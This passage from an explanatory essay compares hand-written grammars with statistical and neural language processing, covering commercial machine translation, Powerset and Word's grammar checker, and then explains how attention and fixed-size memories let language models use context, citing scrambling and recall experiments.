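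In 2013, distance from the training text mattered even more than depth, and hand-written rules had their clearest advantage on text unlike the training text. Trained parsers were weakest on unfamiliar text, even within a single domain. Magerman found that SPATTER did significantly better on test sentences from the end of the training text than on sentences from elsewhere.

In nearly all of these contests, someone who had helped build the winning system also helped run the test. This was true of Magerman as well as the grammar writers. Comparisons where both sides used the same grammar, or where the researchers reported how much the lead shrank under other conditions, are therefore stronger evidence than the rankings alone.

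These contests also cast doubt on the idea that grammars stalled because they were less accurate. With learned preferences, the best grammars could match or beat trained parsers well into the 2010s, at least on sentences they could analyse. But those grammars had taken decades to write and covered one language each, while a team with a treebank could train a parser far more quickly. The grammars' advantage on unfamiliar text also depended on the trained parsers having learned from a single newspaper. Language models learn from text of nearly every kind, so much less of what people give them is unfamiliar.

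## Grammars in commercial products

Unlike entrants in a parsing contest, a company has to pay linguists to write a grammar and keep it up to date, and to pay for the machines that run it. Machine translation best shows how much these costs mattered, because companies have sold it using rules, statistics, neural networks and, most recently, language models.

### From SYSTRAN to Google

The translation company SYSTRAN grew out of the Cold War. In the 1950s and 1960s, American officials hoped to follow Soviet work on space and atomic physics by translating hundreds of thousands of pages of technical literature (Pigott, 1993). Linguists at Georgetown University tried to put their knowledge of Russian and English into a form a computer could use. Peter Toma, who had worked there, founded SYSTRAN in 1968. Its programs analysed each sentence with hand-written rules, looked up the words in large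 dictionaries and used more rules to arrange the translation. By 1991, a customer could buy a system of this kind for less than $100,000 (Church, 1991).

IBM's speech researchers tried to translate without hand-written rules. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes a program that learned to translate French into English from a large collection of sentence pairs. It used the same formula as IBM's speech recogniser, with the French sentence in place of the sound, to find English that was both natural and a good match for the French. In American government tests, where 1 was a perfect score, Candide's fluency rose from 0.51 in 1992 to 0.58 in 1993, and its score for preserving meaning rose from 0.58 to 0.67. SYSTRAN's translations were less fluent but preserved more of the meaning, which is what readers of technical reports mostly need. Peter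 Brown and Robert Mercer, two of Candide's leaders, left IBM for a hedge fund in 1993.

Google took up the statistical method a decade later, while still licensing SYSTRAN's software for most languages. In April 2006 Franz Och, who led the work, announced a statistical system for Arabic and English. Och (2006) explains the choice in *Statistical machine translation live* by saying that rule-based systems "require a lot of work by linguists to define vocabularies and grammars". Google's system instead learned from billions of words of text.

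The following March, the Reuters report *Google Seeks World of Instant Translations* (Tanner, 2007) gave an example of what such a program can learn. Vladimir Putin's interpreter had once called the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder "Führer", a word that means "leader" but Germans associate with Hitler. Och hoped his program would avoid this because "Bundeskanzler" (federal chancellor) is perhaps 100 times as common before Schröder's name. Both words are grammatical there, so choosing between them is a matter of preference, like the choices that Bender couldn't set by hand in her Japanese grammar.

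By October 2007 Google had completely replaced SYSTRAN with its in-house system, according to Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011). A blogger quoted in Stoa's *In-house machine translation at Google* compared the two systems on English and German and found no clear winner, with "a lot of garbage results on both ends". Microsoft launched its own translation site in September 2007, but used SYSTRAN for most of the text and offered its in-house system only for texts about computers, according to Google Operating System's *Microsoft Launches Translation Service* (2007).

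So two rich companies made opposite choices at nearly the same time. Switching meant Google no longer had to license another company's software, and it already employed a team that specialised in statistics, so it might have switched even if the quality had been equal. The number of languages covered is better evidence that cost mattered. In March 2007 Google's own system translated three languages to and from English. By January 2011 Google Translate covered 58 languages, including Latin, Yiddish and Haitian Creole. The DELPH-IN grammar writers have mature grammars of five languages after more than thirty years, although a detailed grammar is harder to produce than a rough translation.

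The statistical method needed a lot of computer memory and documents that people had already translated. Och told Xconomy that the best systems held hundreds of gigabytes of data in memory at once, which his team managed with software that Google had built for web search. For languages without translated documents, he said, "we cannot build systems." For other languages, machine translation was cheap enough for Google to offer it for free. Google (2012) estimated that its system translated about a million books' worth of text a day, roughly what all the world's professional translators produced in a year.

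### Neural translation

Google replaced its statistical system in turn in 2016. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, report that a neural network reduced translation errors by about 60 per cent. But they didn't count errors. Bilingual raters gave each translation a score from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the old system averaged 3.694, the neural one 4.263 and human translators 4.636, so the neural system closed

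(4.263 − 3.694) / (4.636 − 3.694) ≈ 0.60

of the gap between the old system and people. The raters saw only single sentences from news sites and Wikipedia, so the result says little about longer texts. It is still a large gain, and the design needed no adjustments for particular languages.

SYSTRAN gave up relying on rules the same autumn. It had already sold a hybrid for years, in which a statistical program corrected the output of the rules. Crego, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems*, describe neural systems for 32 language pairs and count the errors in 50 sentences translated from English into French:

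| Kind of error | SYSTRAN's rules | Google's statistics | SYSTRAN's neural system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong meaning for the context | 39 | 14 | 14 |
| Word order and fluency | 44 | 30 | 5 |
| Tense, endings and agreement | 9 | 14 | 9 |
| Words left out | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| All errors, including other kinds | 139 | 89 | 83 |

The rules did as well as the neural network on tense, endings and agreement, the main subjects of grammar books. They did far worse at choosing the right word and a natural word order. For example, they translated "33 senior Republicans" as "33 républicains supérieurs", as if they were superior to other Republicans. This fits the evidence from parsing, where grammars had trouble choosing among possibilities they already allowed. Fifty sentences is a small sample, and SYSTRAN was promoting its new product, but it had no obvious reason to make its old one look bad at word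 order and good at agreement.

The neural system also made a new kind of mistake by translating a complaint as praise. Rule-based programs don't normally do this, though their translations may be clumsy. A French hotel guest complained of a window that didn't shut properly, a lot of noise and a bad night's sleep, and the neural system's translation was "The room was very clean and the room was very clean."

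Updating a trained translation system became much faster. SYSTRAN adapted a general English–French system to medical documents by training it further on 4,393 lines of medical text. Each pass through the text took less than 50 seconds, and after one pass the system scored nearly as well as one retrained from scratch, which took more than 17 hours. Chiticariu and colleagues had argued in 2013 that companies preferred rules partly because they are quick to change, but for translation, at least, this advantage was already shrinking.

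Language models have since taken over some of the work. Google used PaLM 2 to help add 110 languages to Google Translate in June 2024. In December 2025 it announced that its newer model, Gemini, would improve the translation of idioms and slang. Such models learn mainly from untranslated text, so the limit Och described matters less, but they still need some text in each language.

### Powerset

Powerset, a search company founded in 2005, licensed the hand-written English grammar and XLE parser that had beaten the Collins parser in 2004. An ordinary search engine of the time indexed the words on a page, so it had little way to tell "Microsoft bought Powerset" from "Powerset bought Microsoft". Powerset parsed every sentence and stored who did what to whom. It then parsed each search the same way and looked for matching relations. *Powerset's natural language search system* (2012), a former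 employee's account, says Powerset also relied heavily on keyword matching when this failed.

The same account estimates that this parsing made indexing perhaps 100 times as expensive as for a keyword engine. The index was also many times larger, as Powerset's co-founder Steve Newcomb explained in an interview reproduced in the opencog-dev mailing list's *blog bit*. The company rented computers from Amazon and expected to finish indexing the web by early 2008. When its search engine opened to the public that May, it covered only Wikipedia.

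Timings from the 2004 contest give a rough idea of why parsing Wikipedia was more practical than parsing the web. The complete grammar took 985 seconds to parse 560 sentences, or about 1.76 seconds each. If Wikipedia had 50 million sentences, 100 processors could parse it at that speed in about ten days. Twenty billion sentences from the web would take 1,000 processors more than a year, and many of the pages would have changed by then.

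But this is very little computation by present standards. Training GPT-3 took about a trillion arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word, or some 26 trillion for a 20-word sentence. A processor doing five billion operations a second would have needed about nine billion to parse the same sentence. OpenAI used roughly 3,000 times as much computation on a sentence as Powerset would have. Powerset's parses could make search results only slightly better, which didn't justify the expense of parsing the web. Computing is much cheaper now, and companies also expect much more from a language model.

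Microsoft bought Powerset in the summer of 2008 for a reported $100 million, according to Advanced Television's *Microsoft acquires Powerset* (2008). One of Powerset's language specialists, commenting on Language Log's *Powerset bought by Microsoft* (2008), expected Microsoft's resources to extend the technology to the entire web soon. Boulton's *Microsoft-Powerset Won't Divorce Google from Search Dominance* (2008) reports that in September Microsoft was testing some of Powerset's features on a small percentage of its search users.

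An old page from ParGram, the international project the grammar belonged to, lists 26 people at Microsoft who worked on the grammar or the software around it. They used the grammar to index Wikipedia and other reference works and to choose the short extracts shown under search results. By March 2011, the Wikipedia function of Powerset's toolbar had stopped working and the company's homepage led to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, according to ArnoldIT's *Microsoft and Its Struggles with the Language of Search* (2011). Microsoft researchers later wrote that Powerset's approach wouldn't scale because updating its index was so expensive.

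Cost is a good explanation for why Powerset launched with Wikipedia alone, but the product may have disappeared for other reasons, none of which a better grammar would have fixed. The former employee also recalls a parser that often crashed and a system so complicated that colleagues struggled to agree on what it did. People had learned to search with two or three keywords, which leave a parser little to analyse. Buyers of small companies often want the staff more than the product.

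### The grammar checker in Word

Microsoft had much more success with the grammars whose daily testing Suzuki described. Lucy Vanderwende, who worked on them, writes that the project began in 1991 and that Word's grammar checker has used the parser on every sentence since 1996. The team wrote the rules by hand because nobody had yet trained a parser on the Penn Treebank. The parser also had to handle bad grammar. Vanderwende points out that the treebank contains few ungrammatical sentences, so parsers trained on it may not cope with the errors a checker is meant to find. When Microsoft's parser couldn't analyse a whole sentence, it combined the largest phrases it had built.

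A grammar checker also needs a less complete analysis than a translation program. To detect the mistake in "The boys with the telescope leaves", it has to connect "boys" with "leaves", but it can mostly ignore what "with the telescope" means. If the analysis is uncertain, the checker can leave the sentence alone, and the writer probably won't notice. A translation program has to produce something for every sentence.

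In *Computational Grammar Development* (2012), Miriam Butt and Tracy Holloway King compared Word's grammar checker with their own grammar, which Powerset had used. They adapted their grammar to mistakes that learners of English make, such as "Mary happy". It succeeded on 29 of 50 examples, while Word succeeded on 10. On 11 new sentences by real students, their grammar succeeded on 6 and Word on 5. The second test is tiny, but it suggests that much of the lead in the first test came from tuning the grammar to known mistakes. Word's popularity doesn't show that its checker was good, since people bought Word to write documents and got the checker with it.

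Microsoft spread the cost of the grammar over several products by using the same parser in database searches, the Encarta encyclopedia and its translation service. A small company like Powerset couldn't do this. By 2014 Vanderwende considered the system mature, and only limited development continued.

### The price of a language

Butt and King list four reasons people avoided detailed grammars: they were expensive to write, they broke down on unusual input, they gave too many analyses, and they were slow. They argue that new techniques had dealt with the last three, but don't claim that grammars had become cheap to write.

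The Xerox parser allows a rough estimate of the cost. About 20 linguists wrote grammars for eight languages over nearly 20 years. If all of them had worked full time throughout, which is unlikely, that would be 400 years of work, or 50 per language. At $100,000 a year for salary and overheads, each language would have cost $5 million.

In 2016 SYSTRAN trained most of its neural systems on a single graphics processor that cost about $2,500, and its largest training run took almost a month. Crego and colleagues estimated that the hardware Google used for one language pair cost about $250,000. Neither figure includes the engineers' salaries, but one team could work on dozens of languages, whereas a linguist who has finished a French grammar has to redo much of the work for Japanese.

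The hardware figures also leave out the cost of the text. SYSTRAN's English–French system learned from 9.3 million sentence pairs, with about 220 million English words. A professional translator doing 2,500 words a day, 220 days a year, would need 400 years to translate that much. The trained system therefore depended on about as much skilled human work as the highest estimate for all eight Xerox grammars. But parliaments, companies and publishers had already paid for the translations for their own use, while a grammar writer's employer had to pay for every rule. De Hilster's complaint that rules grew with headcount is right about the labour companies had to buy, but not about the total labour behind each kind of system.

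### Where hand-written grammars survive

This comparison changes for a language with few translated documents. Butt and King list a rule-based translation system for Murrinh-Patha, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, among the uses of their grammars. In Norway, the University of Tromsø has built a grammar checker for North Sámi, which has perhaps 20,000 speakers. The checker uses the same type of rules as the English Constraint Grammar and runs in ordinary word processors. No company is likely to earn back the cost of such a program, so public money pays for most of this work.

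Another way to make grammars affordable is to simplify the language, as in technical writing. Aircraft manufacturers write maintenance manuals in Simplified Technical English, which limits the vocabulary and generally allows each approved word only one meaning. Boeing built a checker for it around a hand-written parser in the 1990s. If a writer uses a forbidden construction, the checker can flag the sentence for rewriting, whereas a parser for newspapers has to handle whatever journalists write.

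Other projects use grammars to produce sentences. Grammatical Framework, a programming language for grammars that Aarne Ranta began developing at Xerox's Grenoble laboratory in 1998, starts from a description of a meaning and uses a separate grammar to express it in each language. Its developers have proposed it for Abstract Wikipedia, a Wikimedia project approved in 2020 that aims to generate articles in many languages from a single shared description. The proposal doesn't show that the project uses it, and volunteers there write their own functions for turning facts into sentences. But the task suits hand-written rules, because the description already specifies who had the telescope and the program only has to produce one correct sentence saying so.

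## How neural language models carry context

The descriptions behind Abstract Wikipedia would specify who had the telescope, but a language model has to get such facts from the text. In the comment that veqq reproduced, Roux says language models work because "at each step they compress the whole context into a meaningful vector". The context is all the text before the word the model is about to predict, which may be a whole document. Roux's description fits the last step of the calculation but not how these models retain information from a text. Some earlier networks did put everything into one vector, and they had trouble with long sentences.

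### Word vectors and the two banks

A neural network works with numbers, so it represents each word as a vector. Programs learn these vectors from large amounts of text. "Telescope" and "binoculars" occur near many of the same words, so they end up with similar vectors, and much of what a network learns about one applies to the other. According to Nautilus' *Last Words Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, the early gains from neural networks in language processing came mostly from word vectors, not from having many layers.

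A model with a single vector for each word gives "bank" the same vector in "Bill rowed to the bank" and "Bill owed money to the bank", a blend of rivers and finance that doesn't work well for either sentence. Since about 2018, language models have instead computed a new vector for every occurrence of a word. They start from the general vector and mix in information from the surrounding words, so "rowed" moves "bank" towards rivers and "owed money" moves it towards finance. A hand-written dictionary would have two entries for "bank" and the parser would have to choose one, whereas contextual vectors don't require anyone to decide how many senses the word has.

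Most large language models process text from left to right, so a word's vector can reflect only the words up to that point. In "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed", the vectors for "bank" are identical. The sentences first differ at "steep" and "closed", whose vectors can combine the new word with the words before it.

### One vector for a whole sentence

The translation networks of 2014 had two parts. An encoder took in the original sentence one word at a time and updated a single vector after each word:

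new vector = f(old vector, next word)

The function f is the same at every step, and training sets its parameters. After the last word, a decoder generated the translation from the final vector, with no further access to the original sentence. The vector was the same size regardless of the sentence's length.

*On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) tested such a network on English and French. It used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The network scored 21.0 on sentences of 10 to 20 words, but only 13.9 on sentences of all lengths. A statistical system scored 32.0 and 33.3 on the same two sets, so the longer sentences weren't simply harder to translate.

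One long sentence was about reconciling access to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools and playgrounds. The network's French translation was about balancing children's rights within the limits of a blood collection business. Cho and colleagues suspected that the vector was too small to hold a long sentence, so the network had to drop some topics to keep others.

Their results also allow other explanations. The network was trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, so longer ones were unlike its training data. Its vocabulary was also limited to 30,000 words in each language, and a long sentence is more likely to contain a word outside it. On sentences without unknown words, the gap between the two scores shrank from 7.1 points to 3.6. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) reports that splitting long sentences into clauses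 and translating each one separately also helped, but this makes the input both shorter and more like the training sentences.

### Attention

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) removed the need to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. Its encoder kept a vector for every word of the English sentence, and its decoder took a new weighted mixture of these vectors each time it chose a French word. The model had no hand-written rules for choosing articles or ordering words. To translate "the man", it gave weight to both English words, which it needed to choose "l'" over "le", "la" or "les". For "European Economic Area", it started with "Area" and worked backwards, as French word order requires.

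They trained networks with and without attention on the same text, once with sentences of up to 30 words and once with up to 50:

| Longest training sentence | BLEU with one fixed vector | BLEU with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.9 | 21.5 |
| 50 words | 17.8 | 26.8 |

The network with attention scored higher than the one without it, even when it had trained on shorter sentences (21.5 against 17.8), so unfamiliar length can't be the whole explanation. The attention network trained on sentences of up to 50 words did no worse on longer ones. Some of the gain may have come from its new encoder, which also read each sentence in both directions.

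A deeper network could also make better use of a single vector. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reports that a deeper network without attention did much better than a shallow one at nearly every sentence length. On long sentences, it still did worse than the version with attention.

The transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses attention throughout. For each position in the text, it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then calculates

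output at position i = sum over j of w(i, j) × v(j)

w(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / sum over m of exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d)

- i is the position that the network is processing, and j and m run over all the positions it can use.
- q(i) is the query at position i, and k(j) and v(j) are the key and value at position j.
- q(i) · k(j) is a score for how well the query matches the key. To get it, multiply the first numbers of the two vectors together, do the same with the second numbers and so on, and add up the results.
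- d is how many numbers a query or key contains. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with the size of the vectors.
- exp is the exponential function, which makes every score positive and favours the high ones.
- w(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose the text is "the river bank" and the network is processing "bank", whose query is (1, 1). In the invented values below, the first number stands for money and the second for water. The network divides each score by √2 ≈ 1.41 because d = 2.

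| Word | Key | Value | Score | exp(score / 1.41) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| river | (2, 1) | (0, 4) | 3 | 8.34 | 0.62 |
| bank | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 | 4.11 | 0.31 |

The output is 0.07 × (0, 0) + 0.62 × (0, 4) + 0.31 × (2, 2) ≈ (0.6, 3.1), which is mostly water. If the text were "the savings bank" and "savings" had the same key as "river" but the value (4, 0), the output would be about (3.1, 0.6), which is mostly money. The network adds the output to the existing vector for "bank". Real models use far longer vectors, whose individual numbers seldom have such a clear meaning, and repeat the operation many times in each of dozens of layers.

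### What a transformer keeps

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer normally stores the keys and values of every earlier token in every layer, so that later tokens can use them. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate that this takes 136 kilobytes per token in Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore needs nearly 140 megabytes.

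The model predicts the next token using only the top layer's vector for the latest token, which is 5 kilobytes in Gemma 3-4B. It scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing this vector with that token's own vector, then turns the scores into probabilities. Everything the context contributes to the prediction has to pass through this one vector, so Roux's phrase fits the last step.

In a standard transformer, the final vector at each step affects the rest of the text only through the token that the program chooses. At the next step, the model starts from the new token and reads the stored keys and values, which it computed from vectors lower in the stack. It doesn't use the final vector again. Roux writes that models use this vector to "guide the rest of the generation process", but the phrase doesn't match how the model's memory works.

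The stored keys and values contain nothing that isn't in the text. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with six models, once with the store and once recomputing everything from the start, and got identical output. The store saves time, but without it a transformer would have to process the whole text again at every step. Qasim and colleagues also tried five methods that save space by permanently discarding some of the stored entries, and only 5 to 28 per cent of the tokens matched the normal output. This is a harsh measure, since one changed word can change the rest of the text, but it shows that the model still needs the earlier vectors as well as the latest one.

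### How much fits in one vector

A vector can hold a surprising amount of text. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits to identify. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each could therefore identify at most

2,048 × 16 / log₂(128,256) ≈ 1,931 tokens

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how close real models could come to such limits. They put one extra vector in front of a text and adjusted its numbers, without changing the model, until the model could reproduce the text. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens from a book with at least 99 per cent accuracy, but for only 792 tokens of random words. The vector supplied a similar amount of information in both cases, between 4,500 and 4,900 bits, but the model could predict much of the ordinary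 English without it.

The 99 per cent figure is less robust than it sounds, because Kuratov and colleagues measured it while giving the model the correct preceding tokens at each step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that the remaining mistakes tended to come at the very beginning, where they ruined everything the model generated afterwards. The capacity is still real. When Tarasov and colleagues lengthened the text one token at a time and allowed no mistakes, they packed an average of 1,438 tokens into one vector for the same model.

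But the model could do little with a packed vector except reproduce the text. Tarasov and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible of four continuations for a short passage. The model normally got 62 per cent right, but got about 40 per cent when they put a packed version of the passage in front of the original. They conclude that such a vector can steer the model into producing the right tokens without representing their meaning in a form the model can use.

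A program also has to search for a packed vector separately for each text; the model doesn't produce one by reading. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies the vectors that models do produce themselves. It proves that, under standard conditions, two different prompts almost certainly give different vectors at the last token. The researchers also checked about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same vector.

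This doesn't necessarily vindicate Roux, even though a vector that belongs to only one text identifies the whole text. In the proof, the numbers are infinitely precise. If Llama-3.1-8B stores its 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each, there are 2^65,536 possible vectors, fewer than the number of possible 4,000-token texts, so some long texts must share a vector. Even for short texts, a difference between two vectors doesn't mean that the model can use it.

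Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 20-token prompts exactly from GPT-2, an older and smaller model, but they used the vectors at every position. Their program found the first token by trying candidates until one gave the right vector, then used that token to find the second, and so on. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) also used the vectors at every position. Its method recovered up to 97.5 per cent of 10-token prompts, and its mistakes were mostly on common function words.

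*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of Roux's phrase and uses only the last token's vector. It trains a small network to convert this vector into input for a second language model, which then generates a reconstruction of the original text. This method recovered roughly half the tokens in 16-token passages from Wikipedia. One passage began "List of submissions to the 37th Academy Awards for Best Foreign Language Film" and mentioned 18 films, but the reconstruction referred to the 80th awards and 14 films.

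The reconstructions lost more of the original wording as passages got longer. A word-overlap score, where 1 is perfect, fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64. With a smaller model, it was 0.30 for 128 and 256 tokens, although the reconstructions usually stayed on topic. A better decoder might recover more, so these figures are minimums. They still suggest that "meaningful" describes the vector better than "whole context", because the vector reliably holds the gist but not the details. A transformer that needs a detail, such as which year's awards the text was about, can get it from the stored vectors.

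### Models with a fixed-size memory

Some newer language models, including state-space models such as Mamba (2023), carry a summary of fixed size from one token to the next, as the encoders of 2014 did. This summary doesn't grow with the text, so long texts take much less computation to process.

Roux's description fits these models better than it fits transformers. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) follows what Mamba-2 does with a question about the northern border of the state that contains the Space Needle. The question never mentions Seattle, but in one layer, "Seattle" was the word researchers could read most strongly from the memory between the end of "Needle" and the end of the question. The model had worked out the city and carried it forward. This doesn't always happen. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" never became prominent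 in the memory.

A memory of fixed size can't hold everything. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the simple task of copying a string. Suppose a memory has three bits, so it can be in 2³ = 8 states. There are 2⁴ = 16 strings of four letters made from A and B, so some strings must leave the memory in the same state, and the model will then write the same answer for each of them. It can therefore copy at most 8 of the 16 correctly. In general, with S possible states and strings of L letters from an alphabet of D letters, the model can correctly copy at most a fraction S / D^L of the strings.

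A transformer can copy a text by searching the original for the last few tokens it generated and outputting the token that comes next there. In "Bill saw the man with the telescope", looking up "the" gives both "man" and "telescope", but looking up "saw the" gives only "man". The method works as long as the sequence it looks up occurs only once in the original.

The limit on fixed memories matters only for fairly long texts. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that even a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens, so they also trained transformers and fixed-memory models to copy strings of random letters. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-memory models. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba and an older recurrent network dropped to zero accuracy almost as soon as the strings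 got longer, while the transformers' accuracy fell much more slowly. Mamba had therefore failed to learn a method of copying that worked on longer strings, so lack of space wasn't its only problem.

Jelassi and colleagues then gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Transformers did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text. A model can often predict the next word from the gist of a text, but it needs the exact digits to retrieve a phone number.

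Recall matters in ordinary text too. If an article introduces someone called Maria Oslund, a model that later reaches "Maria" can predict "Oslund" only by recalling it. In *Zoology* (2023), Simran Arora, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues compared 17 language models, some of which used attention and others filters to combine words. The models with attention predicted text better, and differences in this kind of recall accounted for 82 per cent of the gap. One model with attention was better at recall than a model 20 times as large without it.

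*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), by Arora and colleagues, describes how a larger memory improves recall but slows generation. The same group found in *Just Read Twice* (2024) that models with a fixed-size memory answered questions better when the prompt contained the document twice. On the first reading, the model has to fill its memory before it reaches the question.

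Several recent designs combine both kinds of memory. In Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, three of every four layers have a fixed-size memory and the fourth has full attention. This reduces the stored keys and values by up to 75 per cent. Gemma 3-4B also saves space, but its 29 memory-saving layers use only a window of recent tokens, while five others can use the whole text. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) concerns a design in which the number of summaries grows so slowly that doubling the length of the text adds only about one. Designers have kept some full attention, which suggests that a compressed summary is not enough. Researchers were still trying to improve recall in November 2026, when *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* came out.

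### What a grammar rule can use

A hand-written rule can use only the context its author specified. The simplified French rule for subjects that follow their verbs checks whether the verb already has a subject and what comes directly after it. Nothing else in the text can change the result, even if it is informative. In a model with attention, any earlier word can affect the output, and training determines how much.

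Suppose a paragraph begins "Bill had bought a telescope" and later continues "Bill saw the man with the telescope". A grammarian could add a rule that attaches "with the telescope" to "saw" if an earlier sentence says that the person who saw the man had acquired the telescope. But that earlier sentence might say that Bill borrowed or found the telescope, call it "the instrument", or refer to Bill as "he". With ten verbs for acquiring things, three ways to refer to the telescope and two to refer to Bill, the condition has 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 forms. A later sentence might also say that the man had acquired the telescope from Bill. If that sentence can take 60 forms too, there are 3,600 combinations.

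A good grammarian would group the verbs into a class and write a separate component to work out what "he" and "the instrument" refer to. This shortens the rules, but each component can make mistakes, and the clues can still conflict. Ten yes-or-no clues have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A program that adds up a weight for each clue needs only ten weights. With enough examples, a neural network can also learn which combinations matter.

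A transformer also compares all 4,950 pairs of words in a 100-word text, many times in every layer, so the number of pairs wasn't an obstacle in itself. Because every comparison uses the same formula, a graphics processor can do thousands at once, and nobody has to write a separate condition for each kind of pair. Layers also help relate three words, because one layer can add information about "Bill" to the vector for "bought", and the next can add the combination to the vector for "telescope". Counting each pair once per layer, two layers make 9,900 comparisons, whereas a rule that tried every set of three words would have to check 161,700 sets.

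People still can't easily tell which part of the context determined a model's answer, and attention weights can mislead them. In the packing experiments, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the packed vector one layer at a time. The model's answers got worse when they blocked it in the early layers but barely changed when they blocked it in the late layers, which had given the vector the most weight.

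## Experiments on context and on rival explanations

Attention weights can mislead, so researchers often test the use of context in a cruder way. They remove or scramble part of the text and measure how much worse a model's predictions become. The usual measure is perplexity, which comes from the model's loss:

loss = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

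perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, which is about the uncertainty of guessing among 50 equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

### Scrambling the earlier text

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that carries a fixed-size memory from word to word. They trained the networks normally, on about a million tokens of *Wall Street Journal* text or two million of Wikipedia, and damaged the context only during testing.

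The networks used about 200 tokens of context on average. Adding all the text before the last 150 tokens of newspaper text, or the last 250 of Wikipedia, improved perplexity by only about 1 per cent. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect, but replacing them with random words made the networks' predictions somewhat worse, so they seem to have got little more than a topic from distant text. Nearby vocabulary mattered a great deal. Deleting the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from everything more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65 per cent, while deleting as many words at random raised it by 17 per cent.

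Newspaper sentences averaged 21 tokens, so 200 tokens is nine or ten sentences, roughly the amount of text Roux's paragraph grammars would have had to cover.

A network that has never seen scrambled text may predict badly just because its input looks strange, even if the scrambling removed nothing it needed. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged this and called their losses upper bounds. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, got round the problem by training a new transformer for each kind of damage. The training text was about 103 million words of Wikipedia. Each model had 512 tokens of damaged text, followed by intact text leading up to the word it had to predict. O'Connor and Andreas then calculated how much of the benefit of the earlier text the damage had destroyed:

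share lost = (loss with damaged text − loss with intact text) / (loss without the text − loss with intact text)

| Damage to the earlier 512 tokens | Share lost, predicting the next 256 tokens | Share lost, predicting the 256 after those |
|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | 41% | 84% |
| Groups of three words shuffled, each group intact | 31% | 50% |
| Words shuffled within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
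| Sentences shuffled, each sentence intact | 17% | 14% |
| Only names and quantities kept | 39% | 31% |
| Replaced with still earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

Unlike the LSTMs, these models benefited from the order of distant words. They also learned more than the topic from those words, because other text from the same document was a poor substitute. But they could do without much of the grammar. Shuffling words within groups of three can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man", yet for the nearer predictions it removed only 14 per cent of the benefit. Deleting everything except nouns and verbs removed 13 per cent. According to the paper's abstract, shuffling the words within sentences also removes less than 15 per cent, but in the paper's detailed results the loss is 55 per cent for the later predictions.

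All these percentages are shares of a small total. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens reduced perplexity by only about 4 per cent.

*Language Re-generation* (2026), which describes models trained to restore scrambled English sentences, suggests why local shuffling does so little harm. Ordinary sentences had a perplexity of 129 under GPT-2. Local shuffling raised this to 3,903, and restoration brought it back down to 204. After a full shuffle, perplexity was 6,143, and restoration reduced it only to 1,398. When words have moved only a little, a network can often recover their original order, so the shuffling doesn't remove much information.

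In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text with the same 1,024-token context, then calculated the loss separately for each token position. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the beginning of the context, but they stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving through the whole context. This is good evidence that part of transformers' advantage over LSTMs comes from making better use of longer context.

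### What newer models use

These early results came from small models. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) used two far larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to measure how much the order of earlier words helps at different distances. It compared intact and scrambled context in ten collections of text from six language families. The benefit of word order was still measurable nearly 1,000 tokens back, about 20 times as far as in the 2018 LSTMs. The benefit fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the distance in tokens.

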